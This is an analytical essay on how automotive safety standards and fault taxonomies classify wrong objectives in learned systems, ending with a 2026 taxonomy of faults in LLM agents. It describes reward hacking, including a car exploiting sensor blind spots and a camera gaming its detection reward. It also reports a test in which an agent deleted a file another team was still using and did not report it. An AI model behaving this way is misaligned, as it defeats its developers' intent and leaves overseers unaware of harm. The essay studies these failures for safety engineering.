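| Functional requirement | The car detects a red light and stops before the line |
| Technical requirement | The camera reports the light's colour at least 60 metres before the line |
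| Software requirement | If the light is red, the program requests braking early enough to stop at the line |

An engineer can check the 60 metres by calculation. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that reacts after one second and then brakes at 3 m/s² needs 13.9 + 13.9² / (2 × 3), or about 46 metres, so the requirement is strict enough for that speed. A reviewer can later trace the braking code back to the hazard.

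Each check in this chain compares a requirement with the one above it, so a team that never thought about red lights could pass every check and still build a car that runs them. ISO (2022) acknowledges in the introduction to ISO 21448 that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". ISO (2011) also excluded "nominal performance", roughly how well a system does its job when it is working properly. ISO is now revising ISO 26262, and comments on a working draft of its vocabulary closed in March 2026.

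### When examples replace the specification

Nobody can write complete rules for what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on labelled pictures instead. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) argue in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that this violates the standard's assumption that engineers can fully specify each component and verify it against its specification.

The rule "brake if the light is red" applies to every red light the car will meet, while a set of 100,000 pictures gives the right answer only for those pictures, and few of them may show dangerous situations, which are rare on the road. Training can't replace verification either, because it fits the network to the pictures, and success on those same pictures is weak evidence of how the network will perform on the road.

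Engineers can still complete the upper part of the chain by requiring the car to identify pedestrians, tracing that requirement to a hazard, and specifying what the training data should contain. Salay and colleagues also suggest partial specifications. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, a program can discard any detected pedestrian above that height.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's methods remain usable, giving double weight to those it highly recommends. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply. If there is a specification but people can't interpret the network, 97% of the testing methods apply but only 26% of the verification methods do. They scored the two obstacles separately, so presumably fewer methods would apply to a network with both.

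Unlike a training set, a reward function is a formula that covers every trip, including trips nobody has simulated. A reviewer could compare the driving agent's reward *d* with the safety goal about red lights and see at once that something is missing. The connection between the reward and the trained agent is less reliable, because the agent has experienced only some of the situations the formula covers. The agent that learned to stop for queued cars failed for this reason.

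Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) write in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that without a formal specification, there can be a mismatch between "designer objectives" and "what the model actually learned". They list this as a gap between machine learning and the safety standards, but do not give it its own fault category.

### The lawbreaker and the car that can't see

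Salay and colleagues write that faults in the reward function used in reinforcement learning can cause surprising failures, and give two examples that draw on earlier work in AI safety. In one, a car breaks the law to reach its destination sooner. In the other, a car loses points for driving too close to other vehicles, so it learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors that stop it from "seeing" how close it is.

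They conclude that such hazards may be unique to machine learning but "can be traced to faults", and so fit ISO 26262's existing guidelines. This implies that they consider a wrong objective a fault.

The lawbreaking car resembles the driving agent with the forgotten penalty, although a coding error could produce the same behaviour. The other car is harder to diagnose. Suppose its reward deducts points whenever the sensor reports a gap of less than 10 metres, and the sensor tends to lose vehicles at a certain angle. The code matches the design, but the design bases the penalty on the reported gap instead of the real one. Pan and colleagues would call this a wrong ontology. Engineers could use the simulator's true distances in the reward or improve the sensor.

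Salay and colleagues treat the possible loss of driving skill differently, and recommend a broader definition of hazard to include such cases. Drivers who rely on automation may lose some of their skill and become less able to respond when needed, which can reduce safety "even though there is no system malfunction or misuse". But a car that breaks the law because its reward favours doing so may also be working exactly as designed, so the two cases differ only if a bad reward counts as a fault.

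A wrong reward counts as a fault in the 2004 vocabulary, because a specification can itself be faulty. The answer is less clear under ISO 26262, which deals with faults that make a system deviate from its intended functionality. ISO 21448 defines intended functionality as "specified functionality". If the developers required the car to obey the law and then wrote a reward that ignored the requirement, the reward fails verification, and Salay and colleagues are right. If the reward is the only specification, a car that breaks the law has not deviated from its specified functionality.

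Their position was easier to defend in 2017, when ISO 21448 was still under development and ISO 26262 was the obvious standard to apply to any hazard from a car's software. In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki already describe the coming standard as covering unsafe behaviour without a malfunction, but they concentrate on supervised learning, in which examples are labelled with the right answers.

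### What makes an output incorrect

After discussing rewards, Salay and colleagues argue that faults specific to machine learning, whether in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set, can only raise the component's error rate. They reason that the resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input, as in most other software, so engineers need no new kind of failure analysis.

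The claim makes sense for a network that recognises pedestrians because each test picture has a label. An agent that learns from rewards has no list of correct actions, so something else has to determine which outputs are errors.

A wrong reward can't serve as the standard for judging errors. Measured against *d*, the driving agent makes an error when it stops at a red light, because it loses 50 points by stopping. Perfect training would reduce its error rate to zero, and it would run every red light. On this reading, the agent has no failure to trace to a fault, which contradicts the claim about lawbreaking cars.

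If the correct action is the one the safety goal requires, running a red light is an error and the two claims are consistent. But the engineers then need a safety goal about red lights that they wrote independently of the reward. A team that forgot red lights would have no such goal and would measure a low error rate in its tests.

Even when a system has the right goal, its error rate doesn't show whether its errors follow a pattern. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour. If it meets 36 red lights in that hour and makes one wrong decision at each, its error rate is 0.1%. Another car with the same error rate might make 36 harmless steering errors at random moments.

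The difference matters for one remedy that Salay and colleagues recommend, which is to run redundant networks with different designs and training sets and look for disagreement. If two networks each err randomly and independently in 0.1% of decisions, both will be wrong about once in a million decisions. But two agents that both learned from *d* would run the same red lights, so comparing them would not reveal this error. Salay and colleagues also suggest a "safety envelope" that allows the agent to choose only among behaviours known to be safe. This would work better, although its designers would still have to exclude running red lights.

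Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2020) raise a related objection in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*. Salay and colleagues had found that about 40% of the standard's techniques for individual software units do not apply to machine learning. Radlak and colleagues point out that this leaves open how well the remaining techniques would deal with the new failures and hazards. They would also start the machine-learning work in the concept phase, when a team defines what the system is for, instead of at the software stage. They concentrate on supervised learning, but an early start would also suit a reward function, because its omissions often date from the concept phase.

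### Functional insufficiencies in ISO 21448

The full title of ISO 21448 is *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. ISO published a forerunner in 2019 and the first full edition in 2022. Humbatova and colleagues used the forerunner for their definition of a fault. The standard covers hazards from two kinds of *functional insufficiencies*.

An *insufficiency of specification* is a "specification, possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour, or to an inability to prevent or deal with foreseeable misuse. In one of ISO's examples, a cruise control system drives too close to the vehicle in front because its following distance is incompletely specified. In another, the specification leaves out an uncommon road sign, so the car can't respond to it properly.

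A *performance insufficiency* has the same effects, but it comes from a "limitation of the technical capability", such as a short-range sensor or a processor that is too slow.

Both need a *triggering condition*, a specific feature of the situation that sets off the hazardous behaviour. If an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a motorway, the inaccurate recognition is the performance insufficiency, and the circumstances that made the sign look like a vehicle are the triggering condition.

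These definitions do not include mistakes or motives as criteria, so leaving out the red-light penalty would create an insufficient specification whether the omission was deliberate or accidental. The 2020 taxonomy is less clear about deliberate omissions.

The standard also uses risk as a criterion for behaviour, and defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". An assessor can therefore object to a car that runs red lights without establishing what its developers privately wanted, which avoids much of the difficulty of reconstructing intentions after the event.

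The drawback is that an unintended goal counts only if it is dangerous. The reward *d* increases with every metre travelled, so an agent might also take its passengers on long detours. Its developers would be unlikely to want that, but if the agent drove carefully, the detours would not be a functional insufficiency. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) likewise included traffic rules only where breaking them could lead to safety hazards. The scope statement of the 2022 edition no longer mentions traffic rules, but the definitions still require hazardous behaviour or a problem with misuse. A car that saved time by using an empty bus lane might break the law without meeting either condition.

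ISO concedes that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, which are built into a design rather than caused by random hardware breakdowns. It keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures. Salay and colleagues could therefore still call a bad reward a fault, but engineers would look to ISO 21448 for guidance on addressing it.

### The three red-light cases under both standards

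Neither standard applies to an agent that exists only in a simulator, so suppose the developers put each of the three driving agents into a production car.

| Case | Closest category | Triggering condition |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error in the objective | Systematic fault (ISO 26262) | Not needed |
| Wrong objective, correctly coded | Insufficiency of specification (ISO 21448) | A red light |
| Right objective, wrong goal learned | Insufficiency of specification, if the data requirements left out empty roads | A red light with no queued cars |

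With the *coding error*, the design includes a penalty, but a plus sign in the code turns it into a reward. ISO 21448 excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers, so this one belongs under ISO 26262. However, the plus sign is in the training program, which never runs in the car, and the car's own software may execute the trained network perfectly. But ISO 26262 also includes a process for qualifying development tools, so an assessor could record the plus sign as a fault in a tool.

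The *wrong objective* fits the definition of an insufficient specification almost word for word, since the specification is incomplete and a red light activates the omission. An empty road doesn't change this, because ISO treats other traffic as a condition under which a hazard can cause harm, not as the source of the hazard.

The classification is less certain if the specification for the whole car mentions red lights and only the reward leaves them out. ISO 21448 also covers insufficient specifications for individual elements of a system, which would include the reward. But the reward would fail verification against the specification for the whole car, which makes it look like an ordinary systematic fault under ISO 26262. An assessor would need to see the requirements for the whole car as well as the reward's design document to know whether this had happened.

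The agent that *learned the wrong goal* is the hardest to place, but it fits "insufficient specification" better than "performance insufficiency". ISO's examples of performance insufficiency all concern limited abilities, whereas this agent sees red lamps clearly and brakes well but uses those abilities for the wrong goal. ISO's notion of a specification includes requirements that engineers derive during development, even if their organisation doesn't call them a specification. The requirements for the training data were therefore insufficient if they did not include empty roads.

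If the developers asked for empty roads and the simulator failed to provide them, the simulator was faulty. If the agent trained on some empty roads but still learned to stop only for cars, the only category left may be performance insufficiency. That category applies if reliable learning counts as a technical capability.

ISO 21448 is more useful for finding this problem than for naming it. Under the standard, engineers look for potential triggering conditions and evaluate how the car responds to them. A red light on an empty road is such a condition, and testing it once would expose the problem, even if the engineers didn't know which goal the agent had learned.

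### What 499 driving bugs had in common

Both standards prescribe what carmakers should analyse, while *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, by Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), shows what developers of driving software fixed. It covers Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, and Autoware, an open-source system that the US Department of Transportation has used. Both systems are intended to drive cars without a human driver in certain areas.

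The researchers collected changes the projects had accepted by mid-2019 and whose title or tags contained a word such as "fix", "bug", "error" or "incorrect". Two people examined each change independently and resolved their differences, which resulted in a set of 499 bugs.

| Root cause | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm implementation | 139 |
| Incorrect configuration | 136 |
| Incorrect documentation | 49 |
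| Incorrect assignment of variables | 47 |
| Incorrect condition logic | 30 |
| Incorrect numerical computation | 29 |
| Missing condition checks | 20 |
| Misuse of memory | 15 |
| Misuse of internal or external interfaces | 11 |
| Incorrect data structures | 10 |
| Concurrency | 6 |
| Other | 7 |

None of these concerns the planner's objective. Garcia and colleagues describe a planning component that calculates the best path for the car by solving an optimisation problem that accounts for safety, speed and comfort. Programmers write this problem by hand, and it can be wrong in the same ways as a reward. For example, if it gives too little weight to comfort, the ride will be jerky even when the planner solves the problem correctly.

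Planning also had the most bugs, 135 of the 499, compared with 83 in perception. Some of the planning bugs may well have been wrong objectives. A missing consideration would probably count as an incorrect algorithm implementation, a category for faulty logic that no simpler correction would fix. A badly chosen weight could count as an incorrect numerical computation, a category that includes incorrect values. But Garcia and colleagues define root causes as mistakes that developers make in code, so their labels don't show whether the code departed from its design or followed a bad one.

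Seven bugs affected how the car handled traffic lights. Five were in perception, one was in the map and one was in planning. Three of the seven came from incorrect data structures. These few cases suggest that developers fixed how the car recognised traffic lights more often than how it responded to them.

This keyword search, like the filters in the 2020 study, would have missed a repair with a title such as "Add red-light rule to planner". But it was less strict than the search Humbatova and colleagues used for commits, because it required only one matching word.

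The 499 bugs would also be hard to sort by ISO's definitions, which depend on whether a behaviour is hazardous. Only five of the bug reports explicitly described a safety or security problem, although Garcia and colleagues think many of the 140 bugs that affected driving were probably safety-critical.

Two of these researchers and five others later examined 1,331 fixes made to the two systems up to November 2023. Their paper, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025), added root causes for spelling and syntax mistakes and for software dependencies, but still had none for a wrong objective. The study included only fixes that changed a single file, so it would have left out a new rule that needed edits to both the planner and its settings file.

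They also classified what each fix changed, which makes the objective a little easier to see. The most common pattern was an improvement to path planning, at 22.9%. Another, *logic amendment*, covers changes to logic that causes "incorrect or undesired behaviors", and made up 2.1%. "Undesired" could include code that did what its programmer intended. More specific labels cover 88 changes to how the car stops or parks and 60 to its rules for changing lanes. The label would be the same whether a new lane-changing rule corrected a programming error or replaced a rule that the developers had come to regret.

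## Causes of machine-learning error in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448 discusses machine learning briefly in an annex. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as ISO/PAS 8800, develops that material into a full specification. It covers AI in the safety-related electronics of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262's treatment of malfunctions and extends ISO 21448's treatment of functional insufficiencies, which can lead a vehicle to cause harm even though nothing has malfunctioned. It also applies to some AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its own performance and doesn't need to perceive the road.

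Engineers who follow the specification build an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe enough. ISO provides principles for this argument and few detailed requirements, because it considers AI too varied and fast-changing for a fixed list.

ISO sells the 172-page publicly available specification (PAS) for 227 Swiss francs. The free preview contains the introduction and the contents list, so for most clauses only the headings are free to read. A worked example from Britain supplies some of the missing detail.

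### From root cause to dangerous behaviour

According to its introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 includes a causal model of how functional insufficiencies arise, which engineers can use to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. The model takes up about three pages, with headings for a cause-and-effect chain, root cause classes, and a classification of errors by their impact on safety. The preview does not name the root cause classes.

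*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, applies the specification to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images. Hawkins works on the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's committee for vehicle electronics.

In Hawkins's restatement of the requirements, AI errors come from functional insufficiencies, which have root causes and triggering conditions. The chain might look like this for the sign detector, and for the driving agent that earns reward only for distance:

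| Step | Sign detector | Driving agent |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Too few training images of heavy rain | A reward that leaves out red lights |
| Functional insufficiency | The network recognises stop signs poorly in rain | The agent hasn't learned to stop for red lights |
| Triggering condition | Heavy rain | A red light |
| AI error | The network reports no stop sign | The agent chooses to drive on |
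| Effect on the vehicle | The car passes a stop sign | The car enters a junction on red |

The rain example comes from Hawkins, whose team had too few images of heavy rain and added artificial ones. The other column shows that a wrong reward could be a root cause in the same model. It is uncertain whether ISO/PAS 8800 has a class for a wrong reward. No heading in its table of contents mentions rewards, loss functions or reinforcement learning, while the clause on data runs to about 15 pages.

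ISO/PAS 8800's attention to data helps classify the agent that learned to stop for queued cars, which was the hardest of the three driving agents to place under ISO 21448. Developers have to look for dataset gaps that could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, find their causes and specify countermeasures. A simulator that never shows a red light on an empty road has such a gap, so "dataset insufficiency" is a reasonable label for this agent's problem, although the term suits a fixed collection of pictures better than a simulator.

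Hawkins notes that developers must still follow ISO 26262 to deal with "classic systematic faults". ISO/PAS 8800 also has a clause on confidence in the software tools that developers use to build AI models. A mistake in a training program, such as the plus sign in the agent's reward, may fit under that clause more naturally than among faults in the car itself.

As its heading suggests, the classification of errors probably depends on what an error could do to people, regardless of what the developers wanted. Hawkins also refers to "contributing AI errors", presumably those that can help cause a breach of a safety requirement. An agent that took its passengers on long but careful detours would make no such errors.

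### From missed stop signs to a single score

A wrong objective could enter when engineers turn a safety goal for the whole car into requirements for its AI. ISO's clause on this step describes a general workflow, then devotes about two thirds of its text to supervised learning. The headings cover the range of inputs, limits on faulty outputs, and the choice of metrics and thresholds.

Hawkins starts with an analysis of the vehicle that sets a maximum number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. From this and other considerations, such as braking distance, come three requirements for the sign detector:

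- It must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames (individual camera images) in which there is one within 80 metres.
- It must avoid reporting a stop sign where there is none, in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Part of the original goal can disappear in this step. Suppose the car is allowed to miss one stop sign per 1,000 miles, passes 100 of them in that distance, and has each in view for 60 frames. The detector is allowed to miss 5% of the 6,000 frames, or 300. If it misses three frames of every sign, it still detects each sign in 57 frames. But if trees partly cover five of the signs, the detector might miss those five in all 60 frames and detect the rest perfectly. It would still meet the requirement, with 300 missed frames, but the car would drive past five stop signs without stopping, five times the permitted number.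 Hawkins adds that the system's designers can specify how many detections the car needs for each sign, and such a requirement would reveal the problem.

The second requirement shows how easy it is to word a requirement badly. Hawkins writes that the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". The intended meaning is clear from the context, but the sentence could also be read as permitting a detector that falsely detected a stop sign in 98% of frames.

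Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. A network usually gives each detection a confidence level, so developers can raise recall by accepting less confident detections, but this risks more false alarms. Average precision is the precision averaged over every level of recall from 0 to 100%. A detection counts as correct only if the network's box overlaps the sign's true position closely enough.

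Suppose a network finds 92% of the stop signs in the test images, draws every box perfectly and raises no false alarms, but cannot find the other 8% at any confidence level. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 92% and counts as 0 after that, so its average precision is 0.92. The network passes the test, which has a threshold of 0.90, but fails the first safety requirement, which is to find at least 95% of the signs. Raising the test's threshold to 0.95 would ensure that a passing network finds at least 95% of the signs at some confidence level, though perhaps with too many false alarms.

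Hawkins anticipates this kind of problem and requires engineers to justify that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements. The numbers are illustrative, so they are not evidence that real projects choose bad thresholds. But the score strongly influences the finished system, because Hawkins's team trains many networks, keeps those that reach the threshold, and picks the one with the best balance between missed signs and false alarms. An error in the score would therefore affect the system much like an error in the training objective.

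The loss function doesn't appear in any of Hawkins's requirements. Developers must be able to trace their data requirements to the safety requirements, whereas Hawkins's team records its training choices and the reasons for them in a development log. Hawkins doesn't cover every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, so ISO may deal with loss functions elsewhere.

The omission matters little for a sign detector, since a badly chosen loss would usually lower the score on separate test images. It matters more for a driving agent, because the agent's reward contains decisions about speed, comfort and traffic rules, and its developers may have no separate score that covers all of them.

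The example also shows how a network with a sound objective could learn the wrong thing. The images came from German roads, although the car was to drive in Britain. The team removed signs that Britain doesn't use and confirmed that the two cameras were comparable, but Hawkins mentions no check on where the signs stood. German signs are mostly on the right of the road and British ones on the left, so a network could learn to look mainly to the right and still do well on German test images. The requirement that training images represent what the car's camera will see covers this difference, but someone would have to think of sign position when applying it.

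### "Alignment of intention"

One heading in ISO's draft of August 2024, "Alignment of intention", seems to address unintended goals directly. The section is no more than about a page long and appears in an annex on architectural and development measures, between advice on monitoring and modifying AI systems and advice on the hardware and software that will run them.

The section may well have remained in the published edition, where the annex has the same title and is 15 pages long instead of 16. But the published contents list gives only the titles of annexes, and the free previews of both versions omit the annex's text, so it is unclear what ISO asks developers to do. The section's heading could refer to the gap between what developers want and what a system learns, or to something narrower, such as whether a car correctly interprets its driver's intentions.

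The section on alignment is in an annex that is "informative" in ISO's sense, meaning that it contains guidance and no requirements, so a carmaker could conform to the specification without following it. The annex lists measures, while the root cause classes are in the main text. Even if the section describes the driving agent's problem exactly, including it in the annex would make alignment something developers can work on but would not make a wrong objective a recognised cause of error.

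### Reward hacking as a risk factor

A more general document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), does name the problem. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote this technical report for all industries. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

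A short section of the report, "Reward hacking algorithms", defines these as methods by which AI games its reward function and so finds a mathematically better solution. The danger arises when such a solution breaks assumptions or limits that apply where people will use the system. This description fits the agent rewarded only for distance quite well, since its developers assumed that it would obey traffic lights.

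The report gives the example of a camera that sweeps an area to detect people. Because detections earn reward, the camera learns to follow people and may miss critical events elsewhere. Suppose one person wanders among six zones, and the camera earns a point for every second the person is in view. Sweeping the zones equally earns about 10 points a minute and following the person earns 60, but following leaves the other five zones unwatched.

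ISO and IEC suggest two countermeasures. In one, an independent system checks the reward the AI reports and adapts to counter it. This could help with a car that exploits blind spots in its sensors to avoid a penalty, because the car would be falsely reporting that it had kept its distance. It would help less with the camera, which does have a person in view every second, so the checker would need other information about what the camera is for.

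The other countermeasure is to train a separate reward function in advance, based only on the desired outcome. For the camera, this function might reward noticing critical events in any zone. That would work if the developers could describe the outcome fully, but a team that forgot about red lights in its first reward could forget them in the second too.

Reward hacking appears in a clause on the properties of AI systems and "related risk factors", under issues with learning from the environment, while fault models have their own section in a later clause. Salay and colleagues, by contrast, traced reward gaming to a fault. ISO and IEC define a *systematic failure* as one with a definite cause that people can remove only by changing the design, manufacturing process, documentation or something similar. Running red lights would qualify, if it counts as a failure at all, because the developers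 would have to change the reward and retrain the agent to stop it.

On requirements, the same clause states that AI projects can begin with "vague specifications or vague goals". This can undermine even the definition of tolerable safety, because what counts as a safety function depends on the specification. Vague goals are a likely source of bad rewards, and reward hacking is a result of bad rewards, but the report doesn't connect its passages on the two.

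It is unclear how much of this applies to cars. ISO/PAS 8800 lists what it adapts from the technical report: the framework for safety properties, virtual and physical testing, confidence in development frameworks, and patterns for redundant designs. The safety properties could include reward hacking, but the list doesn't mention it.

### Who would notice a missing requirement

ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Engineers identify hazards for the whole vehicle, following ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving. They then pass safety requirements to the AI developers.

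*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into measurable targets for the AI. ISO 21448 recommends doing so for highly automated cars but, in the paper's words, "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

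A simplified example shows the kind of calculation they want. A car has three sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors fail 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the limited data, the researchers estimate the chances of failure at 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss a pedestrian is

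(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² − 2 × (1 × 2 × 3) / 1,002³,

or about 11 in a million. Testing the whole system without looking inside would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate.

Werling and colleagues are promoting their own framework, but their objection is fair, and the stop-sign example shows why it matters. Hawkins says that an analysis sets the permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, but does not give that number or show how the figure of 95% of frames was calculated from it.

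However, the calculation about pedestrians starts with a hazard that everyone recognises, and improving it would not supply a forgotten requirement. Werling and colleagues give potholes as a contrasting case under ISO 26262. If nobody wrote that the car must adapt its speed to a bad road, engineers will not assess pothole-related malfunctions or add a safety mechanism for them. Forgetting a rule about red lights would have the same effect. Their framework addresses such omissions earlier by defining the product and making someone responsible for systematically searching for undesired behaviour.

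ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that other people have made decisions about the whole vehicle before the AI team starts work. This makes sense for a sign detector, because its developers are in no position to decide how many missed signs are acceptable. It is harder to defend for an agent that learns to drive from rewards, because whoever writes the reward *d* − 1000*v* is deciding for the whole vehicle how much distance is worth running one red light.

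The AI team also has a limited duty to report problems to the engineers responsible for the vehicle. In Hawkins's restatement, the team must report an AI system that doesn't fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them for only some inputs. This duty doesn't require the team to report an agent for running red lights if none of the requirements concerns red lights.

Two other provisions could still expose the omission. Developers are supposed to refine the requirements as they learn from development and testing, and verification has to provide confidence in the "absence of unintended functionality". The verification provision is the closest ISO comes to requiring a check for unintended goals. But testers can recognise unintended behaviour only if they know what the developers intended, and the tests Hawkins describes all measure how well the network detects signs, for instance in artificial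 haze.

| Situation | Who could catch the problem |
|---|---|
| The safety requirements cover red lights, but the reward doesn't | The AI team, by testing the agent against the requirements |
| Neither covers red lights, but some tests include them | A tester who recognises the behaviour as unintended |
| Neither covers red lights, and no test includes them | Engineers who monitor the cars on the road |
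| The agent's unintended behaviour is harmless | Nobody under these standards |

The first situation is well covered, and it may be the most common, since few carmakers would leave traffic lights out of the requirements. The next two depend on someone noticing what the requirements left out, though ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on collecting data from cars in use and retraining their AI. Dangerous wrong objectives are therefore mainly the responsibility of the engineers who analyse the vehicle's hazards, with the AI team as a weak backup. Harmless wrong objectives are outside the scope of a safety standard, even if they annoy passengers.

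### Successor standards in 2026

ISO refers engineers to ISO/TS 5083, among other documents, for hazard analysis. ISO/TS 5083 was still a draft when ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving systems. ISO and IEC planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 to replace the technical report in which they name reward hacking.

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists two related projects that began on 2 June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. New examples could show how the specification applies to systems that, unlike Hawkins's sign detector, learn from rewards.

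A United Nations working group on AI in vehicles heard a presentation on ISO/PAS 8800 in London in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The group asked for another year so it could submit a formal document in June 2027.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a planned ISO 8800 series. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for particular methods. ISO gives machine learning as an example and doesn't mention reinforcement learning separately.

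ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define the terms for the new series. The 2024 specification covers danger from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", which the new series replaces with "AI errors". If the definition of an AI error depends on the safety requirements, an agent that runs red lights makes an AI error only when a requirement forbids running them. A definition that also referred to the intended behaviour would cover cases where the developers forgot to include a penalty for running red lights, but assessors would then need a record of what the developers intended.

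## A 2026 fault taxonomy for AI agents

The taxonomies so far mostly concern networks that developers train themselves. Many newer systems instead rely on a large language model that another company has trained. An *AI agent* of this kind is a program that sends the model a task, instructions and a list of tools, such as a file editor or a web browser. The model replies with an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

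The agent's goal therefore has two sources. The company that trained the model chose the loss and reward functions, and the agent's developer wrote instructions in ordinary language, known as the *prompt*. Either source can fail to express what people want, but the developer can usually change only the prompt and the surrounding code.

### How 13,602 reports became 385 faults

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied faults in 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. (The lead author is not the Shah of *Goal Misgeneralization*.) They searched GitHub for active projects associated with "AI agents" and kept Python projects with more than 1,000 stars and at least 30 issues.

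Two people then decided which of the remaining 47 projects belonged in the study. Their agreement was 0.32 at first, where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.83 after they refined the criteria.

A keyword search of closed issues and accepted code changes produced 24,193 items. The researchers removed those in languages other than English, those about example or test code, and those that involved neither Python files nor documentation. They then used GPT-4.1, a language model, to discard items that did not concern bugs. In a trial on 68 items that people had already labelled, the model identified 97% of the bugs and classified 83% of all items correctly. This step left 13,602 items, from which the researchers drew a random sample of 385.

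They read the sample in batches of 25 and derived their categories from it. They assigned each fault a type, a symptom and a root cause. The 2020 taxonomy classified only causes, so the 2026 taxonomy should be better for recording both what an agent did and what was wrong with its code.

### Where the faults were

Shah and colleagues grouped the types into five dimensions, each corresponding to a part of an agent's design.

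| Dimension | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cognition and orchestration | 83 | A defect in handing out tasks kept "coworker" agents from running |
| Tooling, integration and actuation | 66 | An agent sent a tool empty values instead of the required settings |
| Perception, context and memory | 72 | A program could not download projects with Cyrillic file names |
| Runtime and environment grounding | 87 | Software failed on Apple's chips because its commands assumed a different processor |
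| System reliability and observability | 67 | A program hid the error when someone tried to delete a database in use |

These counts add up to 375, ten fewer than the sample. The researchers also count 37 types but describe only 36. Another version of the paper has 34 types in four dimensions, so the category boundaries are not fixed.

The most common root cause was a change in outside software that the project depended on (19.5%), followed by a mismatch in the form or type of data (17.6%). In the version with 34 types, similar problems rank highest but in the opposite order, with data schema mismatches at 28.0% of 361 root causes and dependency drift at 21.9%.

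A schema describes the form that data must take. Suppose a program asks a language model how many files to delete, and its schema requires a whole number. If the model answers "about 20", the program may crash. Dependency drift occurs when, for example, a new release of a library removes a command that the agent's code still uses. Both problems can occur even when everyone agrees on what the agent is for.

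### Looking for an unintended goal

A recent safety test offers a case to classify under the taxonomy. Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the security company Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams reuse when compiling software. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Suppose all the code around the model ran as written.

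Most of the types plainly don't apply, because they concern things like missing packages, broken connections and incorrect displays. Five come closer:

- *Agent execution failure* covers a faulty control loop, such as one that runs actions in the wrong order. Here the loop ran correctly.
- *LLM misconfiguration* covers a wrong model name or an invalid setting. A valid model with bad habits is neither.
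- *Logic/constraint violation* covers mistakes in the code that processes data before or after it reaches the model.
- *Validation omission* covers missing checks on data, including what the model produces. One could argue that the program should have checked whether the file was in use, but the examples concern badly formed data, and the command to delete this file was perfectly well formed.
- *Implementation defect* covers unintended behaviour, but only when incorrect program logic causes it.

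None of the types covers an agent that pursues an unintended goal while its code works. None of the 12 root-cause headings mentions requirements or objectives either. One of them, which accounts for 13.1% of the faults, covers the behaviour and interfaces of language models, including badly formatted prompts. But a correctly formatted prompt can still omit an instruction to leave files in use alone, just as the driving team's design document omitted red lights.

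The closest match is a symptom, *role deviation and hallucination*, which applies when an agent takes on a wrong identity or "produces outputs that violate role or task specifications". The version with 34 types has a similar symptom called "Agent Behaviour Anomalies". An engineer could use either to record what the agent in the build cache did, at least if its instructions had told it to leave such files alone. The engineer would still have to choose a fault type, and Shah and colleagues trace these deviations to prompts, memory or coordinating code that fail to constrain the model. They do not consider whether the model's own training might cause them.

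They also looked for statistical links between symptoms and causes, which might help an engineer trace bad behaviour to a fault. Their measure, *lift*, is the frequency of a cause among faults with a certain symptom, divided by its frequency among all faults. The lift between failed logins and code that mishandles expired credentials is 181.5, but in a sample of 385 faults, a lift this high is possible only if the cause occurs at most twice. Such links are useful hints for debugging, but they are weak evidence about agents in general.

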